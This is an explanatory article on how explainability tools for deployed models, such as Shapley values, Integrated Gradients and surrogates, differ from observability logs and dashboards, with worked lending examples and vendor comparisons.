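# Explainability tools for deployed AI models and how they differ from observability dashboards

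## What a log records and what an explanation adds

Companies use explainability and observability tools to keep track of the AI models they have deployed. An observability tool records what went into a running system, what came out, how long it took and where it failed. An explainability tool gives an account of why a model produced an output. Companies use both on predictive models, such as those that score credit applications, and on language models and agents (programs in which a language model chooses its own steps and calls other software). Vendors often sell the two together under one name, though they need different things from the model and are used to answer different questions.

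A refused loan shows the difference between a log and an explanation. Suppose an applicant has debts above 40% of her income and missed a card payment last year. The lender's model estimates her chance of default at 27%. Because the lender's cut-off is 20%, its website rejects her within a second. The applicant is invented, but the lender's record of her would look much like a real one.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises logs, defines a log in its *Observability primer* as a timestamped message from a service. For a model, the useful kind is a prediction log, which has one row per request. *Log requests and responses to inference tables*, a manual from Databricks, which hosts models for other companies, lists the columns: an identifier, the time, a status code, the delay in milliseconds, the raw request, the raw response, the model, and the user who made the request.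 A retired Databricks manual, *Inference tables for monitoring and debugging models*, also includes the model's version. So the lender would have her inputs, the 27%, the version and the time, plus the cut-off if its own software records it.

Even the log itself can be incomplete, although *What is AI observability?*, an IBM guide (Robertson and Kosinski, 2025), describes logs as complete and immutable. Databricks, for example, does not guarantee delivery of its logs and does not log requests or responses above 10 MiB. Requests that end in certain errors may also leave no row in the log.

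A dashboard summarizes many rows at once using metrics, which OpenTelemetry defines as aggregations of numeric data over a period. Average delay is a simple metric. Drift, which is harder to measure, is a change from a reference period in a model's inputs or outputs (or, in some products, in the explanations of those outputs). *AI Observability*, a guide from the data-platform company Snowflake, gives the example of a model that used to class 10% of cases as high risk and now classes 35% as high risk, though the business expected no change. The guide distinguishes this prediction drift from data drift, where the inputs change, and concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and real outcomes changes.

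The error rate is harder still, because the log does not contain it. Someone has to match each prediction to what happened later, and in lending that is possible only for people who got a loan. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that recorded 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 (4.2%) ended in default. There is no outcome for the other 5,780 applicants, and they are not a random sample, since the bank turned down the people it thought most likely to default. A dashboard at that bank could not show how many refusals were mistakes.

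A language model's answer in a chatbot may have no later outcome to compare it with. Teams therefore use evaluator scores, which are grades that a rule or a second model gives to each output. An evaluator might, for instance, check for claims that the retrieved documents do not support.

All these numbers can look normal even when the lender can't tell the applicant whether the debts or the missed payment led to the decision, or whether paying off a card would have helped.

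### Three senses of "why"

"Why did the system refuse her?" can be a question about a technical fault. For example, the service that looks up incomes may have timed out, so the model received a zero. To find out, an engineer needs a trace, which is the record of one request's path through the system, made up of spans that each cover one step. OpenTelemetry's promise that observability helps to answer "Why is this happening?" without knowledge of a system's inner workings fits this kind of question. In Snowflake's example for language models, an answer cites the wrong company policy, and the trace can show whether the search step fetched the wrong document or the model ignored the right one. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) argues that for agents the behavioural trace is a more useful unit of explanation than anything inside the model. That is often right for the person who has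 to repair the system, but a trace doesn't help an applicant whose data arrived intact.

Someone who asks for an explanation wants to know which change in the inputs would have changed the output. *Model Explainability*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, draws on philosophy and cognitive science for the point that people usually want to know why X happened instead of some Y that they expected. An explainability tool represents Y with a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs that it compares with the case. For a refused applicant, the baseline might be the average customer or the average approved customer, and the explanation can change with that choice. The explanation is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. Many tools compute that number as a Shapley value, which is the average effect of switching the input from its baseline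 value to its actual value, taken over all orders in which the inputs could be switched.

*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) separates two questions within this second sense. The first is what would happen to the score if her debts were lower, which anyone with the model can answer by changing the input and running it. The second is why the score is high instead of low, which is harder to answer because several changes might each have been enough to lower it. The paper compares this to an election in which a candidate loses by 10,000 votes and ten issues each cost her more than that. Each issue, taken alone, looks like the reason she lost, and no experiment settles how to divide the blame among them. Attribution methods differ mainly in the rule they use to divide it.

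A third reading concerns which activity inside the model carried the information about debt and how it led to the output. Attributions do not show this. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) use attributions throughout their experiments in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, but warn that they support no causal claim about a model's internal mechanisms.

### Reading a record and querying a model

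Once a system has written a log entry, people can read it without needing the model. Fiddler, a company that sells both monitoring and explainability tools, offers monitoring to customers who upload their data without providing a model file, according to its *Simple Monitoring Only Use Case*. Fiddler's *Surrogate Models* says that explanation features need a model on the company's servers, either the customer's own or a surrogate, which is a second model that stands in for it.

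Most explanation methods test the model on cases that never occurred. AWS's *Endpoint requests for tabular data* describes how Amazon's explainer generates synthetic records and sends them to the running model as if they were ordinary requests. It sends so many that AWS's *Troubleshoot SageMaker Clarify Processing Jobs* suggests a bigger machine for customers who find the wait too long. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods share the same basic idea. Each simulates removing an input and measures the effect. Some replace the input with a neutral value, some average over many possible values, and some train separate models without it. Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. These methods need access to the model's internals as well as its answers.

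These are all post hoc explanations, meaning that a method outside the model produces them after training. A local explanation covers one output, such as this refusal, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

An explainability tool has to run the model, so the model must still exist when someone asks for an explanation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, the US consumer finance regulator's commentary on record-keeping for credit, lets a lender that decides purely by computer meet the rule by keeping the information it entered. In most cases, the lender must keep this information for 25 months after it notifies the applicant. That record is enough to reread the case, but to compute a new explanation of the decision two years later, the lender must also have kept the version of the model that made it.

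Synthetic inputs can describe impossible cases. Mase and colleagues point out that mixing values from different people can produce someone who finished high school before birth, or a patient whose lower blood pressure reading exceeds the upper one. The training data contained nothing like these cases, so the model's answers to them may mean little, and the explanation is based on those answers.

### Two models, one log

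Why not simply study the log harder? Here is a log with two rows, the first of them the refused applicant.

| Applicant | Debts above 40% of income | Missed payment | Predicted default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 27% | refuse |
| B | no | no | 8% | approve |

Two different models could have produced this log. Both start at 8% and add 19 points, Model 1 only for high debts and Model 2 only for a missed payment. The rows would be identical under both, and so would any dashboard metric computed from them. But if A pays off her debts and applies again, Model 1 approves her and Model 2 refuses her. Querying the lender's model with an applicant who has high debts and no missed payment would show which one it is, because Model 1 would return 27% and Model 2 would return 8%.

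A longer log would probably contain such an applicant, and that log alone would be enough to distinguish these two models. But a log is not enough in general, because models that agree on every recorded case can still differ on many others. The German bank's scorecard used 13 characteristics. If each could take only three values, there would be about 1.6 million possible applicants, and 9,780 applications would cover at most 0.6% of them.

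Something similar happens with real models. Apicella and colleagues trained neural networks in batches of 100, varying only random choices, such as the starting weights, within each batch. From the networks with close to the best accuracy, they took pairs that gave the same answer to the same input and used four attribution methods to compare which features each network's answer depended on most. These pairs could still differ in their top features, which Apicella and colleagues call decision-basis multiplicity. On tabular data, the kind that lenders use, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap. This result is weaker than the two-row example in one respect, because the networks agreed on the inputs compared but not on every row.

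At least one attribution method, Cohort Shapley, works from a log alone. Mase and colleagues compare eight attribution methods, and only this one, their own, needs no access to the model. It starts from the average prediction over all records, narrows the set to records that resemble the target on one feature and then on more, and credits each feature with the change in the average. They used it on COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, because they had its predictions but not the model.

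But on the two-row log, Cohort Shapley would split the credit for A's score evenly between the debts and the missed payment. It would do so for both models because their logs are the same, even though the missed payment had no effect under Model 1. Mase and colleagues see an advantage in the method's ability to credit a variable the model never used, while granting that this is controversial. It let them measure how race was associated with the COMPAS predictions even though race was not an input. Crediting an unused variable makes sense in a study of fairness, but it gives the wrong answer to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

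### How vendors draw the line

Vendors disagree on how to separate explainability from observability. DataRobot's *AI Observability* distinguishes monitoring, which shows what the problem is, from observability, which helps people understand why it occurred. Its explanation of why comes mostly from slicing prediction data and tracking drift, so it comes closest to answering which part of the system failed. It lists explainability as one of ten components of observability.

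Snowflake uses the word "explainability" both for reading a record and for running a new computation. In the first sense, explainability is one of four capabilities that observability depends on, and it means showing the inputs, context, decision path and evaluation evidence behind an output. A good trace would supply nearly all of that. In *Model Explainability*, the manual for Snowflake's store of predictive models, the word refers to a function that takes input data and returns Shapley values for the predictions on it.

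In a March press release, Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, distinguishes explainable AI, which shows why a model responded in a certain way, from observability, which validates how the response came about and whether people can rely on it. The release also predicts that demand for explainable AI will raise observability spending from 15% to 50% of generative AI deployments by 2028, which makes explanation a reason to buy observability tools. By May, the distinction had shifted, and Gartner (2026) was listing a model's decision-making and "LLM logic" among the things that AI observability tools assess. Robertson and Kosinski, the most cautious of the group, treat explainability as a separate and unfinished field and recommend that observability tools focus on what they can measure.

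Most of these companies sell the software, and Gartner sells advice to its buyers, so their definitions show how the industry uses the terms but are poor evidence of what any product does. A buyer learns more by asking whether an "explanation" feature needs access to the model or only to its records.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A new query does not guarantee a true explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people tend to confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Suppose the lender runs Model 1 and tells applicant A that she was refused because of the missed payment. That explanation is false, even though it is a plausible reason for refusing credit and nothing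 in the log contradicts it.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it. They also rule out testing explanations by asking people whether they seem right, because people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

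Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its answer.

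Using a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short table of points, may not spare a lender this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg accept the distinction between such inherently interpretable models and post hoc methods, but they want the same proof from both. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh parts of its input, as interpretable by design, but later work cast doubt on that.

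They find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is consistent with the two-row example, because the assumption covers every possible input and Models 1 and 2 agree only on the rows in the log. An explanation method should therefore treat them differently.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful in every case, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across models and regions of inputs. Researchers have since developed several scores for faithfulness, which do not always agree. In practice, a lender needs to know whether a tool is faithful enough for applicants like the one the lender has just refused, rather than whether it is faithful in general.

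## Fiddler's explanations of a single prediction

Fiddler mainly sells monitoring. For predictive models, which classify, rank or estimate a number, a customer tells Fiddler what the inputs and outputs are, sends it the records the model produces in use, and watches the results on dashboards. In December 2026, Fiddler's introduction to this product listed accuracy tracking, drift detection and data checks among its key capabilities, but not explanation. The technical manuals still include the explanation features. Fiddler's *ExplainMethod* page for programmers lists six methods: SHAP, Fiddler SHAP, Integrated Gradients, permutation, zero-reset and mean-reset. Fiddler also has Tree SHAP, which is off by default.

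For a single prediction on tabular data, Fiddler lists the input values on the left and draws a coloured bar for each on the right, blue if the input pushed the prediction up and red if it pushed it down. Next to each bar are the attribution and a percentage, which is the attribution divided by the combined length of all the bars. Fiddler offers several attribution methods because credit for a prediction can be divided among the inputs in different ways. For what-if questions, the user can also type over an input and see the new prediction immediately.

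### One applicant, two baselines

Suppose a lender's model uses only two inputs to predict default: credit use (the share of a borrower's credit limit that she has spent) and the number of payments she has missed. The table gives the model's output for six kinds of borrower. All the numbers are invented.

| | No missed payments | One missed payment | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% credit use | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
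| 90% credit use | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

An applicant with 90% credit use and two missed payments scores 0.70. The baseline for explaining that score is a borrower with 30% credit use and no missed payments, who scores 0.20. The explanation has to show how much of the 0.50 difference is due to credit use and how much is due to missed payments.

One way to divide the 0.50 difference in score is to turn the baseline borrower into the applicant one input at a time. Raising credit use first moves the score from 0.20 to 0.30, and adding the missed payments then moves it to 0.70, so credit use gets 0.10 and the missed payments get 0.40. In the opposite order, the missed payments move the score from 0.20 to 0.40 and credit use then moves it to 0.70, so the missed payments get 0.20 and credit use gets 0.30. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages the two, giving 0.20 to credit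 use and 0.30 to the missed payments. Fiddler's screen would show 40% and 60%, and the lender would name the missed payments as the main reason.

With more inputs there are more orders, and the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs and $S$ is any set of them that leaves out input $i$. The quantity $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The bracket is therefore the change in output when input $i$ switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's after the inputs in $S$ have switched. The fraction in front is the chance that exactly those inputs come before $i$ in a random order, which is always one half when there are two inputs.

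The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members, and proved that no other rule has all four of the following properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) goes through the proof.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference get the same credit.
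- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if a lender averages the scores of two models, the attributions for the combined score are the average of the attributions for each.

Vendors often cite this proof, but it applies only for a fixed $v$, and $v$ depends on the baseline. A different baseline for the same applicant could be a borrower who also has 30% credit use but has missed one payment, and who scores 0.35. Raising credit use then adds 0.30 whichever input switches first (0.35 to 0.65, or 0.40 to 0.70), and the second missed payment adds only 0.05. Fiddler's screen would show these attributions as 86% for credit use and 14% for missed payments.

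The main reason has changed from missed payments to credit use, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both sets of numbers satisfy all four properties. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example and conclude that both results are valid because they answer different comparison questions. An applicant who receives only one of them cannot tell which comparison the lender made. If the lender had compared her with someone who had also missed two payments, her missed payments would have received exactly zero, however much the model relied on them.

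### What each method computes and costs

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every combination of switched and unswitched inputs, which means $2^d$ outputs for $d$ inputs. The German bank's scorecard, with its 13 characteristics, would require 8,192 for each baseline. A model with 30 inputs would require more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs, so tools for models with more inputs must approximate the values or use the model's structure to compute them.

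Kernel SHAP, the general form of SHAP that Fiddler uses, approximates Shapley values. It is related to LIME, which makes random changes to a case, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them, giving more weight to changed cases that are close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how closeness is defined. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear formula, but it switches inputs between the case and a baseline and uses weights that lead to Shapley values. These weights favour combinations in which nearly all or nearly none of the inputs have switched. With 13 inputs, a combination with one switched input has 462 times the weight of a combination with six. The formula would give the exact Shapley values if the tool fitted it to every combination, but in practice the tool fits it to a sample.

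Kernel SHAP only needs to send the model inputs and read its outputs, so it works for any model. However, it can be slow, and the sampling adds error. Fiddler writes in its blog post *Integrated Gradients vs SHAP* that it knows of no systematic study of how good the approximation is. Sarpong and Commey cite later work by Covert and Lee that partly fills that gap by deriving the estimator's bias and variance.

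Tree SHAP explains models made of decision trees, which are common in lending. It follows the branches of each tree and tracks what share of the input combinations reaches each leaf. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, that is around 80,000 simple steps. Adding more inputs does not by itself increase this number.

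The three simplest methods change one input at a time. Zero-reset sets the input to zero, mean-reset sets it to its average in a reference dataset, and permutation tries several random values and averages the changes in the prediction. These methods are fast, but their results do not generally add up to the gap. In the example, resetting the applicant's credit use to 30% lowers her score by 0.30, and resetting her missed payments to none lowers it by 0.40. The total is 0.70, but the gap is 0.50. High credit use and missed payments together raise the score by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and one-at-a-time resetting counts that 0.20 twice. Fiddler's statement that the bars always sum to the gap therefore holds for the Shapley methods and Integrated Gradients but not for these three.

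Another problem with zero-reset is that zero is not always neutral. On a credit application, for example, an income of zero means that the applicant has no income. Permutation is confusing because Fiddler uses the word for two calculations. The guide to single predictions describes the one above. *ExplainMethod* describes shuffling a column across the whole dataset and measuring how much the model's accuracy falls, which gives no information about any particular applicant.

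Integrated Gradients takes a different route from the baseline to the case. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving all the inputs together along a straight line instead of switching them one by one. At each point on the line, the method measures the gradient for each input. It averages the gradients along the line and multiplies the average by the distance the input has moved:

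$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ is the case, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case.

The gradient at the applicant's own values can be zero even for an input that changed the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit even though it produced the whole change. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the input the full credit of 1.

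Like the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients gives attributions that add up to the gap between the prediction for the case and the prediction for the baseline, gives zero to an input that the model does not use, and treats interchangeable inputs alike. It also gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, however they are built. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that these and similar properties make it the natural choice among methods that follow a path from baseline to case. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four replacements under different assumptions.

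The two approaches can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For example, a model might output the smaller of its two inputs. If the baseline is zero for both and the actual inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, because neither can raise the output above zero without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

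"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" explains that the researchers argued from properties instead of experiments because they could think of no test that separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of feeding the model unnatural inputs. The properties make the arithmetic consistent, which is useful, but they do not establish that the result describes how the model treats real cases.

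Integrated Gradients requires relatively little computation. Fiddler says it typically takes 50 gradient calculations, and Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300, regardless of the number of inputs. But Fiddler needs access to the model's gradients, and a model made of decision trees has no useful ones because its output moves in jumps. Fiddler recommends Integrated Gradients for neural networks and other models with gradients, and a Shapley method such as Tree SHAP for trees. Ankur Taly, who co-wrote that advice, helped invent Integrated Gradients and later worked at Fiddler, as the blog post discloses. Another limitation of the method is that, on credit data, the straight line from the baseline to the input can pass through meaningless values, such as half a missed payment.

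Other vendors offer similar explanations. According to its *SHAP reference*, DataRobot picks the version of SHAP that suits the type of model and explains the gap between a prediction and the average prediction on the training data. H2O's manual *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page* describes how Driverless AI offers Shapley values and a variant of LIME, and lets customers download the results as reason codes for each prediction.

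### Fiddler SHAP and its confidence intervals

Because a single baseline can decide the main reason given for a prediction, Fiddler SHAP uses many. It follows a method that two of the company's researchers, Merrick and Taly, published in *The Explanation Game* (2019). *The Explanation Game* showed that several existing Shapley methods give exactly the same result as explaining the case against one reference person at a time and averaging the explanations. The methods differ only in how they choose the reference people.

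Suppose half of the lender's reference group looks like the borrower with no missed payments and half like the borrower with one. Averaging the two explanations gives 0.25 for credit use and 0.175 for the missed payments. These add up to 0.425, the gap between 0.70 and the average baseline of 0.275. Credit use looks like the main reason in the averaged explanation, although it wasn't the main reason in half of the comparisons.

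Because the final number is an average over a sample of references, Merrick and Taly could put a standard 95% confidence interval around it:

$$\bar\phi\pm\frac{1.96\times s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average attribution, $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual attributions and $N$ is the number of references. When there are too many inputs to try every order, the paper also gives a version that includes the error from sampling orders.

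The intervals can be very wide. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. With 100 references, the hour of the day got an attribution of −10 bicycles, but the interval ran from −36 to 15, so 100 references were too few to show whether the hour had raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set as references, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the official version of Kernel SHAP displayed a warning when someone used more than 100 references.

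Even the precise average was misleading. It made the hour look almost irrelevant, although the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. The hour raised the prediction relative to some reference hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

Merrick and Taly therefore suggest grouping references that give similar explanations and reporting each group separately. They tried this on a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, using it to explain a well-educated person's surprisingly low score. The person's lack of capital gains accounted for −0.03 when averaged over all references, but −0.70 for a group containing 4.4% of them. Fiddler's manual gives a lending example, in which an applicant gets one set of reasons when compared with people in her region and another when compared with people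 in her profession.

They also suggest choosing the references to fit the question. If a grading program gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know how it differs from essays that got an A−, rather than from the whole class's essays. They applied this to a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club, to explain why a borrower with a high income got a default score of 0.28, which was too high for approval.

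| Input | Credit against all applicants | Credit against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts ranked first in both comparisons, so this real example is less extreme than the invented one above. But anyone who saw only the comparison with all applicants would have concluded that the borrower's debts, credit score and income had nothing to do with the refusal.

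A confidence interval accounts for random sampling within a reference group but not for the choice of group, which can matter more. The customer may have some control over that choice. For scores that cover a whole dataset, Fiddler's *Explainability REST API Guide* has settings for the reference dataset, the number of reference points (from one to a million) and the confidence level. A lender that leaves such settings unchanged is still choosing a comparison, perhaps without realizing it.

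### Filling in the missing inputs

Researchers also disagree about whether the value that $v$ substitutes for a removed input should depend on the other inputs.

Merrick and Taly use the example of a moving company whose hiring model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0. Applicants also report whether they are good at lifting, but the model does not use the answer. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The average score is 0.90 and a man who lifts well scores 1, so an explanation of his score must account for a difference of 0.10.

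Independent replacement draws the missing value from the reference group and ignores the inputs that have already switched. Lifting gets 0 and sex gets the full 0.10, which accurately describes the model because changing the lifting answer never changes the score.

Conditional replacement draws the missing value only from people who match the applicant on the inputs that have switched. Once the lifting input has switched, the only people who match an applicant who lifts well are men, so the expected score rises from 0.90 to 1. Switching the sex input first has the same effect, so each input gets 0.05. To someone checking the company for discrimination, the model would seem to weigh lifting and sex equally, when it uses only sex.

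This happens with real data too. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but conditional replacement also gave credit to the other seven. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the model.

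Conditional replacement is also hard to compute. If an input can take any value, perhaps nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's value. Then whichever input comes first in an order leaves only her own record and gets all the credit. Averaged over every order, all inputs get the same share. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a little noise to the diabetes data gave body mass index and sex identical attributions. Counting people with similar values as matches avoids this, but the results then depend on how similar the values have to be.

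The argument for conditional replacement is that it uses only people who could exist. To explain the man's score with independent replacement, the tool has to run the model on a woman who lifts well, and no such woman is among the applicants. The rule here is so simple that the model's output for her is obvious. With a model that has learned from data, she poses the same problem as the impossible patients that Mase and colleagues describe. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that such cases could distort Shapley values for deep networks.

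Independent replacement seems the better choice for an applicant who wants to know what the lender's model did with her data. It can pick up odd behaviour on combinations of inputs that no real applicant has, but that is still the behaviour of the model that refused her. Conditional replacement mixes in facts about the population, which makes it more useful for a fairness study like the COMPAS one.

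Oracle's explanation tool lets customers choose between an "interventional" and an "observational" setting. Oracle recommends the interventional setting for learning about the model itself, because inputs that the model ignores get no importance. Fiddler SHAP follows Merrick and Taly in using independent replacement. Each reference is a real record, but combining its values with the applicant's may produce unrealistic cases. According to Fiddler's manual, an input with no effect gets zero credit, and inputs carrying the same information share the credit. If the model uses only one of two such inputs, these statements contradict each other, and independent replacement satisfies only the first.

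### When Fiddler does not have the model

According to *Model Artifact and Model Package*, Fiddler requires customers who want explanations to upload the model file and a short program that returns the model's predictions. Some customers can't upload the model because of its size or company rules, or don't want to hand it over because it is valuable. Fiddler can build a surrogate model for these customers, which gives what Fiddler calls "approximate explanations".

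The surrogate is a LightGBM model, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. It works only for tabular data, and Fiddler uses the same general settings for every customer. In September 2026, *Model Artifact and Model Package* still stated that Fiddler trains the surrogate on the "ground-truth labels", meaning actual outcomes, such as whether each borrower defaulted. Customers must also supply a column with the deployed model's predictions, but the page does not mention training the surrogate on them. H2O instead trains its decision-tree surrogate to reproduce the predictions of the model it is meant to explain.

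A surrogate trained on outcomes is a second model of the borrowers, so it can be accurate and still give the wrong reasons for the first model's decisions. In another invented example, a lender has records of 2,000 past loans. Its model receives two inputs, high credit use and a short time in the current job, but gives time in the job no weight.

| High credit use | Short time in job | Borrowers | Defaulted | Deployed model | Surrogate |
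|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 900 | 45 (5%) | 7.5% | 5% |
| no | yes | 100 | 30 (30%) | 7.5% | 30% |
| yes | no | 100 | 5 (5%) | 27.5% | 5% |
| yes | yes | 900 | 270 (30%) | 27.5% | 30% |

In these records, default depends only on whether the borrower has just changed jobs. The deployed model doesn't capture this, but it does reasonably well because most people with high credit use have also just changed jobs. Its predictions match the default rates in each of its two groups. Of the 1,000 borrowers with high credit use, 275 defaulted, as did 75 of the others. A surrogate trained on the outcomes would learn the link to job changes and predict values close to those in the last column.

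An applicant with high credit use and a new job asks why the lender refused her. The average prediction is 17.5% for both models. The deployed model predicts 27.5% for her, and the 10-point difference comes entirely from her credit use. The surrogate predicts 30%, and the 12.5-point difference comes entirely from her new job. If the lender relied on Fiddler's surrogate, it would tell her that she was refused because of her short time in the job, which had no effect on the decision. If she reapplied in a few years with the same credit use, the deployed model would still predict 27.5%. If the lender's cut-off is 20%, paying down her cards would have got her the loan.

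Simple checks on the surrogate might not reveal the mistake. The surrogate predicts defaults better than the deployed model does, and the two models' predictions are only 2.5 points apart for 1,800 of the 2,000 borrowers. They differ by 22.5 points for the other 200, who have one characteristic without the other. A surrogate trained on the deployed model's predictions would learn from those 200 borrowers that only credit use matters. Without such borrowers in the data, it could also identify the wrong input, as with the two-row log.

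Training on outcomes is even riskier in lending, because lenders like the German bank know the outcomes only for the people they accepted. A surrogate trained on those outcomes would learn nothing directly about refused applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation.

Fiddler's *Explainability* contrasts the "high-fidelity explanations" Fiddler can give with the actual model with the approximate ones it can give with a surrogate. *Model Artifact and Model Package* describes surrogates as allowing "qualitative" calculations when a customer can't upload the model, or when explanations are only an occasional extra. A surrogate could be enough for a data scientist who wants a rough idea of which inputs are associated with default, but a lender that has to tell a particular applicant why it refused her would need to run the model that made the decision.

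## Amazon's and Google's alerts on changing feature attributions

Fiddler's coloured bars explain one prediction. If a company computes attributions for thousands of predictions a day and averages them, it gets one number per input feature that a dashboard can chart over time. Attribution drift is a change in those averages compared with the training data or an earlier period. Amazon and Google have offered software that sends an alert when this happens. The chart looks like any other monitoring chart, but the software has to query the model to compute the attributions.

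*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes a case where such an alert helped. In October 2019, a Google engineer received an alert that one input had suddenly become less important to a model that recommends content to billions of users. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. A separate team produced that input, and an infrastructure migration had left it missing for many cases. After the engineer retrained the model, it relied on two other inputs instead, and its accuracy recovered.

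### What the two companies still offer

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify computes the attributions, and SageMaker Model Monitor runs the comparison on a schedule. Amazon closed both to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using them, but Amazon plans no new features. For everyone else, AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends running SHAP, the open-source library that Clarify uses, on a schedule. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says the replacement tools also cover attribution drift, but none of the seven ready-made solutions it lists focuses on it. A new customer would probably have to assemble the alert from parts.

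Google's version has a new name because Google merged its Vertex AI services into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026, as ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* reports. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes attribution monitoring in version 2 of the tool, which is still in preview. For version 1, which has production-level support, it describes only input monitoring.

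Google's attributions come from a separate service, Vertex Explainable AI. Google Cloud deprecated that service in March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. It points customers to the SHAP and LIME libraries. Unless Google finds another source of attributions, its attribution monitoring will presumably end with the shutdown too.

### Amazon's ranking score

Amazon compares the order of the inputs, using a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula:

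$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs, $f_i$ is the input in place $i$ when inputs are ranked by their training attributions, and $f'_i$ is the input in place $i$ when they are ranked by their live attributions. In both sums, $a$ is the attribution from the training data. Dividing by the logarithm gives first place a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. If the order has not changed, the score is 1. Clarify raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

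Suppose a lender's model has training attributions of 0.6 for debts, 0.3 for income and 0.1 for missed payments. The denominator is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.839. If income and missed payments swap places in the live data, the numerator is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.813, and the score is 0.97. If debts and income swap instead, the numerator is 0.728 and the score is 0.87. The first two rows of the table show these cases.

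| Live attribution of debts | Income | Missed payments | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.97 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.87 | yes |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.00 | no |
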